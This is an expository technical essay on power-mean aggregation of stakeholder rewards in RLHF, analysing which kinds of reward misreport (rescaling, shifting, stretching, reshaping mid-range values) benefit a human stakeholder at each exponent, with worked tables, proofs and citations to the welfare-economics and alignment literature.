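# How the power-mean exponent determines which misreport of reward scale pays off

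## Power means, reward scales and misreports

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used way to train an AI system, such as a chatbot, to do what people want. People compare or score the system's outputs, a reward model converts those judgements into numerical rewards, and training then favours policies (complete ways of behaving) that earn high rewards. When people disagree, the developer needs a rule for combining their separate rewards into one score per policy. Power means are a common family of such rules, with an exponent, p, that sets where a rule falls between the average reward and the reward of the worst-off person. Because the score depends on the size of each person's rewards, people can sometimes gain by misreporting them, and which misreport helps depends on p.

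Take two groups, A and B, who rate three candidate policies. Group A then doubles all its numbers.

| Policy | A's true reward | B's true reward | Average | Minimum | Average after A doubles | Minimum after A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Z | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 6.5 | 6 |

If the developer maximizes the average, the doubling moves the choice from Z to X, and A's true reward rises from 3 to 8. If the developer maximizes the minimum, the same doubling moves the choice from Y to Z, and A's true reward falls from 4 to 3.

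A and B are stakeholders, meaning people or groups whose reported rewards enter the training objective.

### The power mean

For positive rewards r₁ to rₙ from n stakeholders, the power mean with exponent p is

Mₚ = ((r₁ᵖ + … + rₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p), with p at most 1.

At p = 1 the power mean is the plain average, and choosing the policy with the highest average is the utilitarian rule. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the rewards. Maximizing that product is the Nash rule, named after John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. As p goes to minus infinity, the smallest reward dominates the sum and the power mean tends to that reward, which gives the maximin rule. If policies tie on the lowest reward, a refinement called leximin, or the egalitarian rule, compares their second-lowest rewards, and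 so on.

For two stakeholders with rewards 1 and 4 the numbers come out as follows.

| Exponent p | Power mean of (1, 4) | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 1.6 | 2 |
| −5 | about 1.15 | 6 |
| minus infinity (minimum) | 1 | infinity |

A policy that gives both stakeholders 2 has a power mean of 2 at every exponent. The unequal policy therefore has a higher power mean than this one when p is above 0, an equal one when p is 0, and a lower one when p is below 0. In this sense, a lower p means more aversion to inequality.

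In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) justify the power-mean family on the grounds that no other class of welfare functions satisfies a short list of axioms that includes monotonicity, symmetry and independence of scale. Independence of scale means that if every stakeholder's rewards double, all the power means double too and the ranking of policies doesn't change. The axiom doesn't guarantee this when only one stakeholder's rewards double, as group A's did.

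Economists and network engineers use the same family with a different parameter. *Width-Independence Beyond Linear Objectives* (Diakonikolas, Fazel and Orecchia, 2018) gives the alpha-fair function as x^(1−α)/(1−α), or the logarithm of x at α = 1. It traces the function to the economist Anthony Atkinson, who ranked income distributions by a parameter for inequality aversion, and connects it to Mo and Walrand's work on sharing network bandwidth. Substituting p = 1 − α turns the sum of these terms into the sum of rᵖ/p, which ranks policies exactly as the power mean does. Atkinson's inequality aversion and the α of alpha-fairness therefore both equal 1 − p. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (Si Salem, Iosifidis and Neglia, 2022) applies the function to people's utilities rather than to their shares of a resource, and AI training uses it the same way.

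*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses α for the exponent called p here, so its α = 1 is the utilitarian rule, whereas α = 1 in the alpha-fairness literature is the Nash rule.

### Why the rewards must be positive, and what nobody observes

The average (p = 1) and the minimum (p → −∞) are defined for any rewards, but the power means between them require positive rewards. At p = 0.5 the formula takes the square root of each reward, which is not a real number if the reward is negative. At p = 0 it multiplies the rewards, and two negative rewards have a positive product, so a policy that gives both stakeholders −3 (product 9) would beat one that gives both 2 (product 4). At p = −1 a reward of zero causes division by zero.

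Xiong and Singh (2025) encountered this problem in *Projection Optimization* when they combined reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour for a language model at p = 0.5, and some rewards came out negative. For a baseline that aggregates the rewards directly, they replaced every negative reward with zero. This baseline ended further from its target than all three competing methods in nine of ten settings, which I read as a sign that the replacement hurts performance. Xiong and Singh suspect that a reward stuck at zero provides no training signal.

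A developer could add a constant to lift every reward above zero, but the data don't determine which one. RLHF usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to all of someone's rewards leaves every predicted comparison unchanged. Zhong and colleagues fix a positive constant for this reason, and they remark that a different constant may lead to a different best policy. For example, the earlier policies (1, 4) and (2, 2) tie under the Nash rule, each with a product of 4. Adding 1 to every reward puts the unequal policy ahead, 10 to 9, while subtracting 0.5 puts the equal one ahead, 2.25 to 1.75.

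The unit of reward isn't comparable between people either. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward gap of 1 means that a person picks the better output about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The unit therefore measures how consistently someone chooses, and comparisons can't show whether a person with a gap of 2 cares twice as much as a person with a gap of 1. Using a common scale doesn't solve this. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) require everyone to report utilities within the same positive bounds, but they warn that this does not make the numbers measurable or comparable between people.

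### Four ways to misreport

Group A's true rewards for X, Y and Z were 8, 4 and 3. It can distort them in four ways.

| Misreport | What A does | A's report for X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Multiplies everything by 2 | 16, 8, 6 |
| Shifting | Subtracts 2 from everything | 6, 2, 1 |
| Stretching the range from one end | Holds the top at 8 and pulls the bottom down to 1 | 8, 2.4, 1 |
| Changing relative values inside a fixed range | Keeps 8 and 3, moves the middle option | 8, 7, 3 |

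Rescaling is called inflating when the factor is above 1 and shrinking when it is below 1. Rescaling, shifting and stretching all preserve A's preferences, because each report keeps Y one fifth of the way up from Z to X, as in A's true rewards. Moving Y from 4 to 7 misreports the preferences themselves, since A now claims to find Y nearly as good as X.

The difference matters because range normalization, the obvious remedy, removes any misreport of scale but not the misreport about Y. In range normalization, the developer rescales each stakeholder's reports so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. This also gives each stakeholder's worst policy a reward of zero, so the power mean needs a further adjustment when p ≤ 0.

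In RLHF, stakeholders often submit comparisons instead of numbers, which limits how they can misreport. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model a strategic labeller as someone who answers as if they had a different reward function. Such a labeller can exaggerate reward gaps by choosing more consistently than they really would, but cannot shift their rewards directly, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the comparisons. If the developer adds a fixed constant C to the learned part of the reward, doubling the learned part turns a reward r into 2r − C, so the exaggeration both rescales and shifts the reward.

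### Which exponents training methods use

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm at the maximin end, intended to keep a majority's preferences from overriding a minority's. The algorithm sorts users into groups and learns a reward model for each. In every round it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy in that group's favour. The paper compared this method with ordinary single-reward training on Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, using a dataset with ten majority users for every minority user. GPT-4 judged the answers against those of the base model. Ordinary training won 55.1% of comparisons under the majority's preferences and 45.1% under the minority's, while MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% and 60.0%. The test used only 50 prompts, so small differences mean little, though the minority's gain is large. GPT-4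 also simulated the annotators, who had no incentive to misreport. Finding the worst-off group is the delicate step, because it compares reward levels across groups, and those levels depend on the unobserved units and zeros of the reward scales.

Zhong and colleagues take the Nash rule as their main case and extend the analysis to the utilitarian and maximin rules. Their contribution is a statistical bound on how far the learned policy can fall short when the developer has limited comparisons from each party. In their motivating example, half the parties value three options at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half value them at 0, ½ and 1. All three options average ½, so the utilitarian rule ranks them equally, while the Nash and maximin rules both select the second option, which everyone values at ½. The analysis assumes that nobody reports strategically.

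Work with a general exponent is newer and more scattered. Kim and colleagues compute small portfolios of reinforcement-learning policies that cover every p from minus infinity to 1. In a public-health example, three policies are enough to stay within 60% of the best attainable welfare at any exponent. They also warn that a small change in p can produce a very different policy, so a developer who picks p loosely may have little control over which policy results.

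Xiong and Singh's method comes closest to steering a language model with an arbitrary exponent. It allows any p up to 1, and they ran it at 0.5 and at the maximin limit. But in those runs the power mean combines objectives such as harmlessness and humour, not the rewards of different people. They treat groups as an extension, in which each group has its own weights and p.

In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the exponent instead determines whose preferences the developer pays to learn. Human labels are expensive, so an AI model guesses most of them. The method buys real labels where they most increase a power-mean type of welfare, calculated from the accuracy of each person's labels. At p = −5, the inequality-averse setting in the experiments, a person whose labels score 0.6 for accuracy gets about 2.7 times the weight of someone at 0.8. Training on the resulting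 data uses no power mean. No one states a reward scale in this scheme, so the misreports in the table above cannot affect it directly.

Other papers apply the power-mean family to related problems. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses it to choose between answering a user and asking for clarification. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) applies alpha-fairness within and across groups of stakeholders, outside RLHF. *APPA* (2026) keeps every group's reward between 0 and 1 and adapts the groups' weights during training, giving more weight to groups the model has served badly so far.

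### Two questions about lying

A rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues define this for RLHF as the requirement that a labeller who answers from their true reward function does at least as well, in expected true reward, as one who answers from any other, whatever data the other labellers supply. They also prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the method of Zhong and colleagues is strategyproof. A weaker version of the requirement allows a gain of at most a small amount ε.

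A developer who still has to choose p faces two questions. The first is which misreport benefits a stakeholder at a given exponent. If stakeholders can only rescale their rewards, the direction that benefits them reverses at p = 0, but they have other options if they can also move the zero point or one end of the range. The second is which exponent makes misreporting least beneficial. This depends on which of the four misreports the developer's method of collecting feedback allows.

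## What the formula implies for rescaled reports

### A rescaled report acts as a weight

When a stakeholder reports c times their true rewards, the effect on the developer's choice is easiest to see in the alpha-fair form of the objective, which ranks policies exactly as the power mean does. The developer then maximizes

r₁ᵖ/p + r₂ᵖ/p + … + rₙᵖ/p,

with log r in place of rᵖ/p when p = 0. Because of the division by p, each term rises with the stakeholder's reward even when p is negative.

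Suppose stakeholder 1 reports c·r₁. The first term becomes

(c·r₁)ᵖ/p = cᵖ · r₁ᵖ/p,

so the misreport multiplies the stakeholder's term by cᵖ. This factor is the effective weight. At p = 0 the term becomes log c + log r₁, and log c is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect the choice.

| Exponent p | Effective weight after doubling | Effective weight after halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
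| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −5 | 0.03 | 32 |

Inflating a report raises the stakeholder's weight when p is positive, and shrinking it raises the weight when p is negative. An inflated report has two opposite effects on the weight. The stakeholder appears to gain c times as much from any improvement. They also appear better off to begin with, and an inequality-averse rule discounts gains to the well-off, here by a factor of c^(p−1). Together the two effects multiply the weight by cᵖ, so the larger apparent gain outweighs the discount when p > 0, the discount outweighs the gain when p < 0, and they cancel when p = 0.

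### More weight never lowers one's true reward

It may seem obvious that a stakeholder benefits from a larger weight, but the claim needs a proof, because the set of feasible policies could be oddly shaped. Let g(x) be stakeholder 1's true term under policy x, and let R(x) be the sum of everyone else's terms. With a truthful report the developer picks x. With a misreport that gives stakeholder 1 a weight w above 1, the developer picks y. Each policy was the best available under its own objective, so

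g(x) + R(x) ≥ g(y) + R(y),

w·g(y) + R(y) ≥ w·g(x) + R(x).

Adding the two inequalities cancels every R and leaves (w − 1)(g(y) − g(x)) ≥ 0. Since w is above 1, g(y) is at least g(x). Because g rises with the reward, stakeholder 1's true reward is at least as high under y as under x. The same steps with w below 1 show that a smaller weight never raises the true reward.

The proof assumes only that a best feasible policy exists, so the set of feasible policies need not be convex or have any other special property. The policies could be three fixed options or every possible setting of a language model's parameters. The other stakeholders' reports could be true or false, as long as they stay the same. The first inequality also shows that the others' terms together fall by at least as much as the liar's own term rises.

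Real training finds only an approximately best policy. If each choice is within ε of the best, the right-hand side of the combined inequality becomes −2ε, and the misreport can lower the liar's own term by up to 2ε/(w − 1). Small misreports are therefore riskier than large ones, particularly near p = 0, where even a large c gives a weight close to 1.

The result shows that a larger weight never hurts a group, though it may not help. In the opening example, groups A and B had rewards (8, 1) under policy X, (4, 5) under Y and (3, 7) under Z, so A preferred X. The factor by which A must multiply its reported rewards to obtain X depends heavily on the exponent.

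| Exponent p | Choice if A is truthful | Choice if A doubles | What A must do to get X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | X | Multiply by more than 1.2 |
| 0.5 | Z | Z | Multiply by more than about 2.25 |
| 0.1 | Z | Z | Multiply by more than about 1,800 |
| 0 | Z | Z | Nothing works |
| −1 | Y | Z | Divide by more than 6.4 |
| minus infinity (maximin) | Y | Z | Divide by more than 4 |

*Cardinal Welfarism*, Moulin's textbook chapter on welfare functions, sets the general version as an exercise. In a choice between two options with positive utilities, a liar can always secure their preferred option by inflating their reported scale enough when p is positive, or shrinking it enough when p is negative. The liar's effective weight cᵖ has no upper limit, so it eventually outweighs any fixed opposition from the others. The same reasoning covers any finite list of policies. Without limits on reported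 scales, a single liar facing fixed reports can therefore dictate the outcome at every exponent except 0.

### The maximin limit

As p goes to minus infinity, the effective weight of any misreport goes to zero or infinity, so the maximin rule needs a separate argument. Suppose A shrinks its report by a factor c below 1, the developer moves from x to y, and A ends up worse off. A's reported reward is then lower at y than at x. The developer could prefer y only if someone other than A has the lowest report at x and no report at y is below it.

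A's true rewards are larger than its shrunken ones, so under the truthful reports that other stakeholder still has the lowest reward at x, and A's reward at y is above that minimum. The developer chose x over y, so someone other than A must have a reward at y no higher than the minimum at x. Both policies therefore have the same minimum, and they tied under both the truthful and the shrunken reports. Except in ties, shrinking never hurts under maximin, and the same argument in reverse shows that inflating never helps.

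Leximin, the tie-breaking refinement of maximin, follows the same pattern for positive rewards, but Moulin gives an example with zeros where it doesn't. Option a gives four people utilities of 1, 4, 4 and 0, and option b gives them 0, 4, 4 and 2. The lowest utility is 0 in both, so leximin compares the second-lowest and picks b, by 2 to 1. If the first person reports triple their true utilities, the second-lowest reported utility in option a rises to 3, and leximin picks a. Inflating therefore benefits the first person, who prefers a, even at the most inequality-averse end of the family.

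The exception arises because tripling zero gives zero. If both zeros were 0.01, tripling would raise the first person's reported utility under b to 0.03 while the minimum under a stayed at 0.01, so b would still win. The lie also fails if the arbitrator can randomize. With true reports, the egalitarian lottery picks a with probability 2/3, which gives the first person an expected utility of 0.67. Tripling lowers that probability to 2/5 and the first person's true expected utility to 0.4.

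### Dividing one unit

A division problem shows how much a rescaled report can gain at each exponent. A developer splits one unit of a resource between two stakeholders, and stakeholder i's reward is aᵢ times their share sᵢ. At the best division, moving a sliver of the resource from one to the other must not improve the objective, which for p below 1 means

a₁ᵖ · s₁^(p−1) = a₂ᵖ · s₂^(p−1), and hence s₁/s₂ = (a₁/a₂)^(p/(1−p)).

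The exponent p/(1 − p) is an elasticity, so when stakeholder 1's reported a rises by 1%, the ratio of shares changes by about p/(1 − p) percent. Suppose both true values are 1, so honest reports give each stakeholder half, and one stakeholder can double or halve its report.

| Exponent p | Elasticity p/(1 − p) | Better misreport | Liar's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | Double | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Double | 0.667 |
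| 1/3 | 0.5 | Double | 0.586 |
| 0 | 0 | Neither | 0.5 |
| −1 | −0.5 | Halve | 0.586 |
| minus infinity (maximin) | −1 | Halve | 0.667 |

A liar who rescales in the wrong direction gets one minus the share in the table. For example, doubling the reported values under maximin yields a share of 0.333. At p = 1, the entire unit goes to whoever reports the higher value, so exaggerating by 1% is enough to get all of it.

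*Group-Fair Online Allocation in Continuous Time* (2020) finds the same neutral point in a problem where a controller divides its time among groups of tasks. At α = 1 (p = 0), groups with equal weights get equal time, however much reward their tasks yield.

The table isn't symmetric around zero. Maximin is exactly as exposed as p = 0.5, and p = −1 as p = 1/3, while exponents between 0.5 and 1 are more exposed than any negative one. The difference comes from how quickly the value of giving the liar more falls as their share grows. Near p = 1 it barely falls, so the developer keeps adding to the liar's share until almost nothing is left for the other stakeholder. Maximin equalizes the reported rewards, so someone who halves their report gets twice the other's share and no more.

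*Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines* (2018) isolates this second effect by dividing the places in a user's feed among publishers with fixed official weights. The resulting shares are proportional to the weight at p = 0, proportional to its square root at p = −1, and independent of it under maximin. All three are cases of weight^(1/(1−p)), and substituting the effective weight cᵖ gives the elasticity above. Under maximin, an official weight therefore has no influence on this division, but a rescaled report does, because its effective weight grows without limit as p falls.

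The sizes in the table depend on the problem, though, as a second case from Moulin shows. People in a shared room divide a radio's airtime between stations, and each person likes exactly one station. Suppose there are two stations with ten fans each, all with a true intensity of 1, and one fan misreports by a factor of two in whichever direction helps. Their station's airtime rises from 0.5 to only 0.520 at p = 0.5 and to 0.512 at p = −1, because the station's other nine fans report honestly. Under maximin it rises to 0.667, the same as if all ten had lied, because the rule depends only on the lowest reported intensity at each station. The increase is nearly as large at maximin as at p = 0.9, where airtime reaches 0.696.

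Maximin can also be much more vulnerable to misreports than the average. Suppose one policy gives rewards (1.1, 1.1) and another gives (100, 1). Maximin picks the equal policy when both stakeholders report honestly. If the first stakeholder shrinks their report by 10%, the equal policy's minimum drops to 0.99, so maximin picks the unequal policy and their true reward rises from 1.1 to 100. The average picks the unequal policy even when both reports are honest. So the division example doesn't show that low exponents are generally safer than high ones. However, the profitable direction of misreporting flips at p = 0 for every set of feasible policies.

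### Objectives and lies the result doesn't cover

The proof requires the objective to be a sum with one term per stakeholder. A developer can meet this requirement by averaging each stakeholder's reward over all possible outcomes and then combining the averages. Berdoz and Wattenhofer use the opposite order. Their agent computes the power mean in each state of the world and maximizes its expected value over time. With that order, inflating a report can backfire even at a positive exponent.

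Suppose p = 0.5. A risky policy gives two stakeholders rewards of (4, 0) or (0, 9) with equal probability, and a safe policy always gives (1.5, 1.5). The expected power mean is 1.625 for the risky policy and 1.5 for the safe one, so the agent chooses the risky policy and the first stakeholder expects a reward of 2. If that stakeholder doubles their reports, the expected power mean becomes 2.125 for the risky policy and about 2.19 for the safe one. The agent then chooses the safe policy, and the stakeholder's true reward falls to 1.5. At p = 0, doubling cannot change the agent's choice, because it multiplies the geometric mean by the same factor in every state.

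That common factor does matter if the developer subtracts something from the mean, and RLHF usually subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Suppose one of two stakeholders doubles their reported rewards. If the objective is the geometric mean minus the penalty, the doubling multiplies the mean by about 1.41 and leaves the penalty unchanged, so the trained model can drift further. If the objective is the sum of logarithms minus the penalty, the doubling only adds a constant. These two versions of the Nash rule pick the same policy when there is no penalty, but with a penalty, only the sum of logarithms picks a policy that doesn't depend on the scale of the reports.

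A lie can also look like inflation without being a rescaling. *Fair scheduling in cellular systems in the presence of noncooperative mobiles* (Kavitha, Altman and colleagues, 2011) studies a base station that assigns a radio channel by an alpha-fair rule, relying on what the phones report about their reception. In one example, the channel is worth 7 to phone 1 about a third of the time and 3 otherwise, and it is always worth 4 to phone 2. Phone 1 sometimes reports good reception when its reception is bad. If it does so half the time, it gains when α is below 1.75 (p above −0.75) and loses when α is higher. If it does so a tenth of the time, it gains when α is below 6.85 (p above −5.85) and again loses when α is higher.

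In this example, the direction doesn't flip at p = 0 because phone 1 reports some of its 3s as 7s and leaves its true 7s alone, which changes the relative values of its options. At p = 0, lying half the time raises phone 1's true average from 2.31 to about 2.49, whereas doubling every report would have no effect.

Kavitha and colleagues also conjecture that max-min fairness would withstand such lies. I would not extend that conjecture to reward reports. In their model, a phone that understates its reception loses out because it receives only the lower rate it claimed. A stakeholder who understates their rewards suffers no such loss, and under maximin they benefit from understating.

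### Why only the Nash rule ignores individual scales

Within the power-mean family, p = 0 is the only exponent at which cᵖ equals 1 for every c. John Nash assumed a matching invariance to scale when he derived his bargaining solution: multiplying one bargainer's utilities by a positive constant must leave the agreement unchanged, because utilities in his theory have no natural unit. His solution maximizes the product of the bargainers' gains over what they would get if talks failed. The Nash rule for rewards instead measures each gain from the zero of that reward scale.

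Rules outside the power-mean family offer no alternative to ranking by the product, as a short argument for two stakeholders shows. A rule that treats them equally must rank rewards of (1, 2) and (2, 1) as tied. If the ranking also doesn't depend on individual scales, doubling the second stakeholder's rewards must preserve the tie, so (1, 4) and (2, 2), which both have a product of 4, tie as well. The same two steps show that any two pairs of positive rewards with equal products tie. If the rule also ranks a policy higher when it is better for both stakeholders, it has to rank by the product.

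In *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, Weymark and Tsui (1997) characterize the continuous rankings of positive utilities, for any number of people, that ignore each person's scale and rank one outcome above another if it is better for everyone. Every such ranking maximizes the product of people's utilities, each raised to a fixed power. If the ranking also treats people equally, the powers are equal, which gives the Nash rule. Moulin likewise reports that, among welfare functions that treat people equally, only the Nash rule is independent of individual scales.

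The result supplies a row missing from a table by Berdoz and Wattenhofer, which lists the exponents allowed under different assumptions about how utilities compare between people. If everyone shares a common scale with a meaningful zero, any exponent is allowed. If only differences in utility are comparable, only p = 1 is allowed. The missing row is for people who share a meaningful zero but each use their own unit, and for positive utilities it would contain only p = 0.

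The drawback of ignoring scale is that the Nash rule (p = 0) discards true differences in intensity along with false ones. In the radio example, it gives each station airtime in proportion to its number of fans, whether they love the music or barely care. Moulin considers this a major advantage when the numbers represent subjective taste, since nobody can verify them, but he finds it less convincing when they represent something else. If the stations broadcast news from the listeners' different home towns, he thinks equal airtime makes more sense. If a rescuer can reach only one of several sinking boats, Moulin would send help to the boat with the most people. A developer with reliable measurements of how much is at stake for each stakeholder would likewise lose information by choosing p = 0.

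The theorems also depend on a fixed zero. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, prove that the Nash rule is the only one that meets their criteria, but they measure utility from a reference state assumed to be among the worst possible for everyone. Weymark and Tsui's result breaks down once utilities can be negative, and the only continuous rankings left are dictatorial, with one person's utility deciding the outcome. The immunity at p = 0 therefore covers stakeholders who multiply their rewards, but not those who can also choose where zero lies.

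## What the formula implies when the zero point or one end of the range can move

### A test for any misreport

Rescaling multiplies a stakeholder's term in the objective by the same factor, cᵖ, at every policy. Other misreports change the term by a different amount at each policy, so they need a more general test. Let u be the liar's true reward from a policy and g(u) the reward they report for it. Let f(u) = uᵖ/p, or log u at p = 0, be the term that enters the developer's objective. The misreport changes that term by

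h(u) = f(g(u)) − f(u).

If h never falls as u rises, the lie can hurt the liar only when policies tie. The two inequalities used for rescaling imply that h is at least as large at the policy chosen after the lie as at the one chosen after an honest report. If h rises with u, the liar's true reward is at least as high too.

A lie that fails the test can backfire. Suppose h is lower at a reward of 5 than at 4. The lie then shrinks the gap between the liar's terms for the policies that give those rewards. If the other stakeholders prefer the policy worth 4 to the liar, the smaller gap may no longer outweigh their preference, and the liar then gets 4 when an honest report would have led to 5.

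For a smooth misreport, h rises wherever

g′(u) · (g(u)/u)^(p−1) > 1.

The left-hand side is the liar's effective weight, which can now vary with their reward. As with rescaling, it has two factors. The factor g′(u) is how much the report exaggerates a small true gain, and the other is the discount for appearing better off or the premium for appearing worse off. When g(u) = cu, the weight equals cᵖ.

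The maximin rule again needs a separate argument, and the one used for shrinking also applies here. Except in ties, a liar cannot end up worse off under maximin by reporting values that keep their policies in the true order and never exceed the true values.

### Reporting everything lower

Suppose a stakeholder subtracts a constant s from all their rewards. Reported gains are the same size as true gains, so g′(u) = 1 and the effective weight is (u/(u − s))^(1−p), which is above 1 whenever p is below 1. In the opening example, Group A's true rewards were 8 for policy X, 4 for Y and 3 for Z. If Group A subtracts 2 from each, it gets the following weights.

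| Exponent p | Weight at reward 8 | Weight at reward 4 | Weight at reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| 0 | 1.33 | 2 | 3 |
| −1 | 1.78 | 4 | 9 |

Reporting everything lower therefore never hurts when p < 1, and it has no effect when p = 1. Understating satisfaction helps even when the rule is far from maximin. At p = 0.5, a stakeholder who can only shift their reports should shift them down, even though one who can only rescale should inflate them.

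The difference between rescaling and shifting is clearest under the Nash rule (p = 0). Group B's rewards for X, Y and Z were 1, 5 and 7, so honest reports give products of 8, 20 and 21, and the developer picks Z. A can't change this by rescaling its rewards. If A subtracts 2 from each of them, the products become 6, 10 and 7, the developer picks Y, and A's true reward rises from 3 to 4. Any subtraction above 0.5 has this effect. A still can't get X, its favourite, because it would have to subtract more than 3, which would make its reported reward for Z negative. The rule requires positive rewards, which limits how far A can shift its report but not how much it can rescale it.

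The exponent can have little effect on the size of the gain. Suppose a developer divides one unit of a resource between two stakeholders, and each one's true reward equals their share. One of them subtracts 0.2 from every reward they report. At any p below 1, including the Nash rule and maximin, the best division equalizes the two reported rewards, so the liar gets 0.6 and the honest stakeholder gets 0.4. At p = 1, every division has the same total reward, with or without the lie.

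The neutral exponent is 0 for rescaling but 1 for shifting, so a developer can't block both lies with a single exponent. Zhong and colleagues note that the utilitarian rule (exponent 1) is the only one in the power-mean family that doesn't depend on where each party's zero is set.

### Stretching upward from a fixed floor

A developer might try to stop shifting by fixing the bottom of everyone's range. Suppose every stakeholder must give their worst policy the same reward l, but may choose how far the other rewards rise above it. A liar who stretches those gaps by a factor c reports

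g(u) = l + c(u − l).

For a c slightly above 1, the reported gains grow by the fraction c − 1, while the reported level grows by only (u − l)/u of that fraction, because the floor stays put. The effective weight at u is therefore above 1 when (1 − p)(u − l)/u is below 1, which rearranges to

p > −l/(u − l).

Slightly inflating the reported scale benefits the misreporter when the exponent is above this threshold, and slightly compressing it does when the exponent is below. The threshold is 0 when the floor l is 0, because the stretch is then an ordinary rescaling. It falls to −1 when the floor is 1 and the true reward is 2.

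A positive floor therefore exposes the Nash rule to inflation. If group A keeps Z at 3 and doubles the gaps above it, its report becomes 13, 5 and 3. The products are then 13, 25 and 21, so the developer picks Y instead of Z. Stretching the gaps by more than 20% is enough to cause this switch.

When p is negative, whether a liar gains by inflating or deflating their reward scale depends on their reward as well as on p. With a floor of 1, inflating the scale slightly raises the weight at the following rewards.

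| Exponent p | Rewards at which a small inflation pays |
|---|---|
| 0 or above | All |
| −1 | Below 2 |
| −2 | Below 1.5 |
| −5 | Below 1.2 |

This makes lying harder, because the same exaggeration can help the liar in one comparison between policies and hurt them in another. For example, with p = −1, a stakeholder whose true rewards from three policies are 1, 3 and 4 could double the gaps by reporting 1, 5 and 7. The difference between the terms for the bottom two policies grows from 0.67 to 0.80, which better protects the liar from their worst policy. The difference between the terms for the top two shrinks from 0.083 to 0.057, so the liar has less influence on which of those the developer picks. Whether inflating helps depends on which policies the developer is seriously considering, and the liar may not know that.

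The threshold also holds only for small lies. At p = −0.5, with a floor of 1 and a true reward of 2, doubling the gap raises the effective weight from 1 to 1.09. Stretching the gap tenfold lowers the weight to 0.78, because the liar appears so well off that the discount on high rewards outweighs the exaggerated gains.

When a developer learns rewards from comparisons, the fixed point is usually a constant inside the range rather than its floor, which changes the thresholds again.

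### Stretching downward from a fixed top

Fixing the top instead is worse. Suppose everyone's best policy must receive the same reward T, and a liar pushes the others down by reporting

g(u) = T − c(T − u), with c above 1.

The liar exaggerates every gain by a factor of c and also appears worse off at every policy except the best one. Both effects raise the weight. The weight is at least c at every exponent up to 1, so no exponent is neutral, and the lie never hurts under maximin either.

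For example, a stakeholder with true rewards of 10, 6 and 4 from policies K, L and M reports 10, 4 and 1, which makes the gaps between rewards 1.5 times as large. A second stakeholder honestly reports 5, 9 and 13.

| Exponent p | Choice if both are honest | Choice after the lie | Liar's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | K | 4 → 10 |
| 0.5 | M | K | 4 → 10 |
| 0 | L | K | 6 → 10 |
| −1 | L | K | 6 → 10 |
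| minus infinity (maximin) | L | K | 6 → 10 |

The same report gets the liar their favourite policy at every exponent p, so they don't need to know which p the developer has chosen.

A developer can create this weakness by accident. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the reasons computer scientists give for putting everyone's utilities on a standard scale. One reason is that the developer may care what fraction of their maximum possible happiness each person gets. Dividing each stakeholder's rewards by their highest reward measures that fraction and cancels any rescaling, but it fixes only the top of the range. If the stakeholder above subtracts 2 from everything and reports 8, 4 and 2, dividing by the maximum (and multiplying by 10, for comparison) gives 10, 5 and 2.5. The division turns the shift into a downward stretch from a fixed top,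 which helps the stakeholder even at p = 1, where a plain shift would have had no effect.

### Lies that survive range normalization

Range normalization fixes both ends of the reward range. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, apply it to reinforcement learning, where the ends are the lowest and highest expected reward that any policy could give a stakeholder. They leave out anyone who is indifferent between all policies, because for them the formula would divide by zero.

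They normalize partly because a person's behavior cannot reveal the unit or the zero of that person's rewards. Aziz adds a strategic reason, but claims only that normalization blocks "trivial" manipulations, such as scaling one's utilities up or down.

Normalization still lets stakeholders misreport the middle of the range. Suppose a stakeholder's true normalized rewards are 1 for their best policy, 0.6 for a compromise and 0 for their worst. They can report uᵏ with k = 2, which gives 1, 0.36 and 0. This keeps both ends and understates the compromise. A true reward of 0.6 means they would be indifferent between the compromise and a gamble with a 60% chance of their best policy and a 40% chance of their worst. By reporting 0.36, they claim that a 36% chance of their best policy would be enough to make them indifferent.

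For a choice among fixed policies, the effective weight of this lie at true reward u is

k · u^((k−1)p).

At p = 0 the weight is k everywhere, and at negative p it is at least k, because u is at most 1. Understating the value of compromises therefore passes the test at every exponent up to 0. At positive exponents the weight exceeds 1 only when u is above a cut-off. For a slight lie, with k just above 1, the cut-off is e^(−1/p), which is about 0.37 at p = 1 and 0.14 at p = 0.5. For k = 2 the cut-offs are 0.5 and 0.25.

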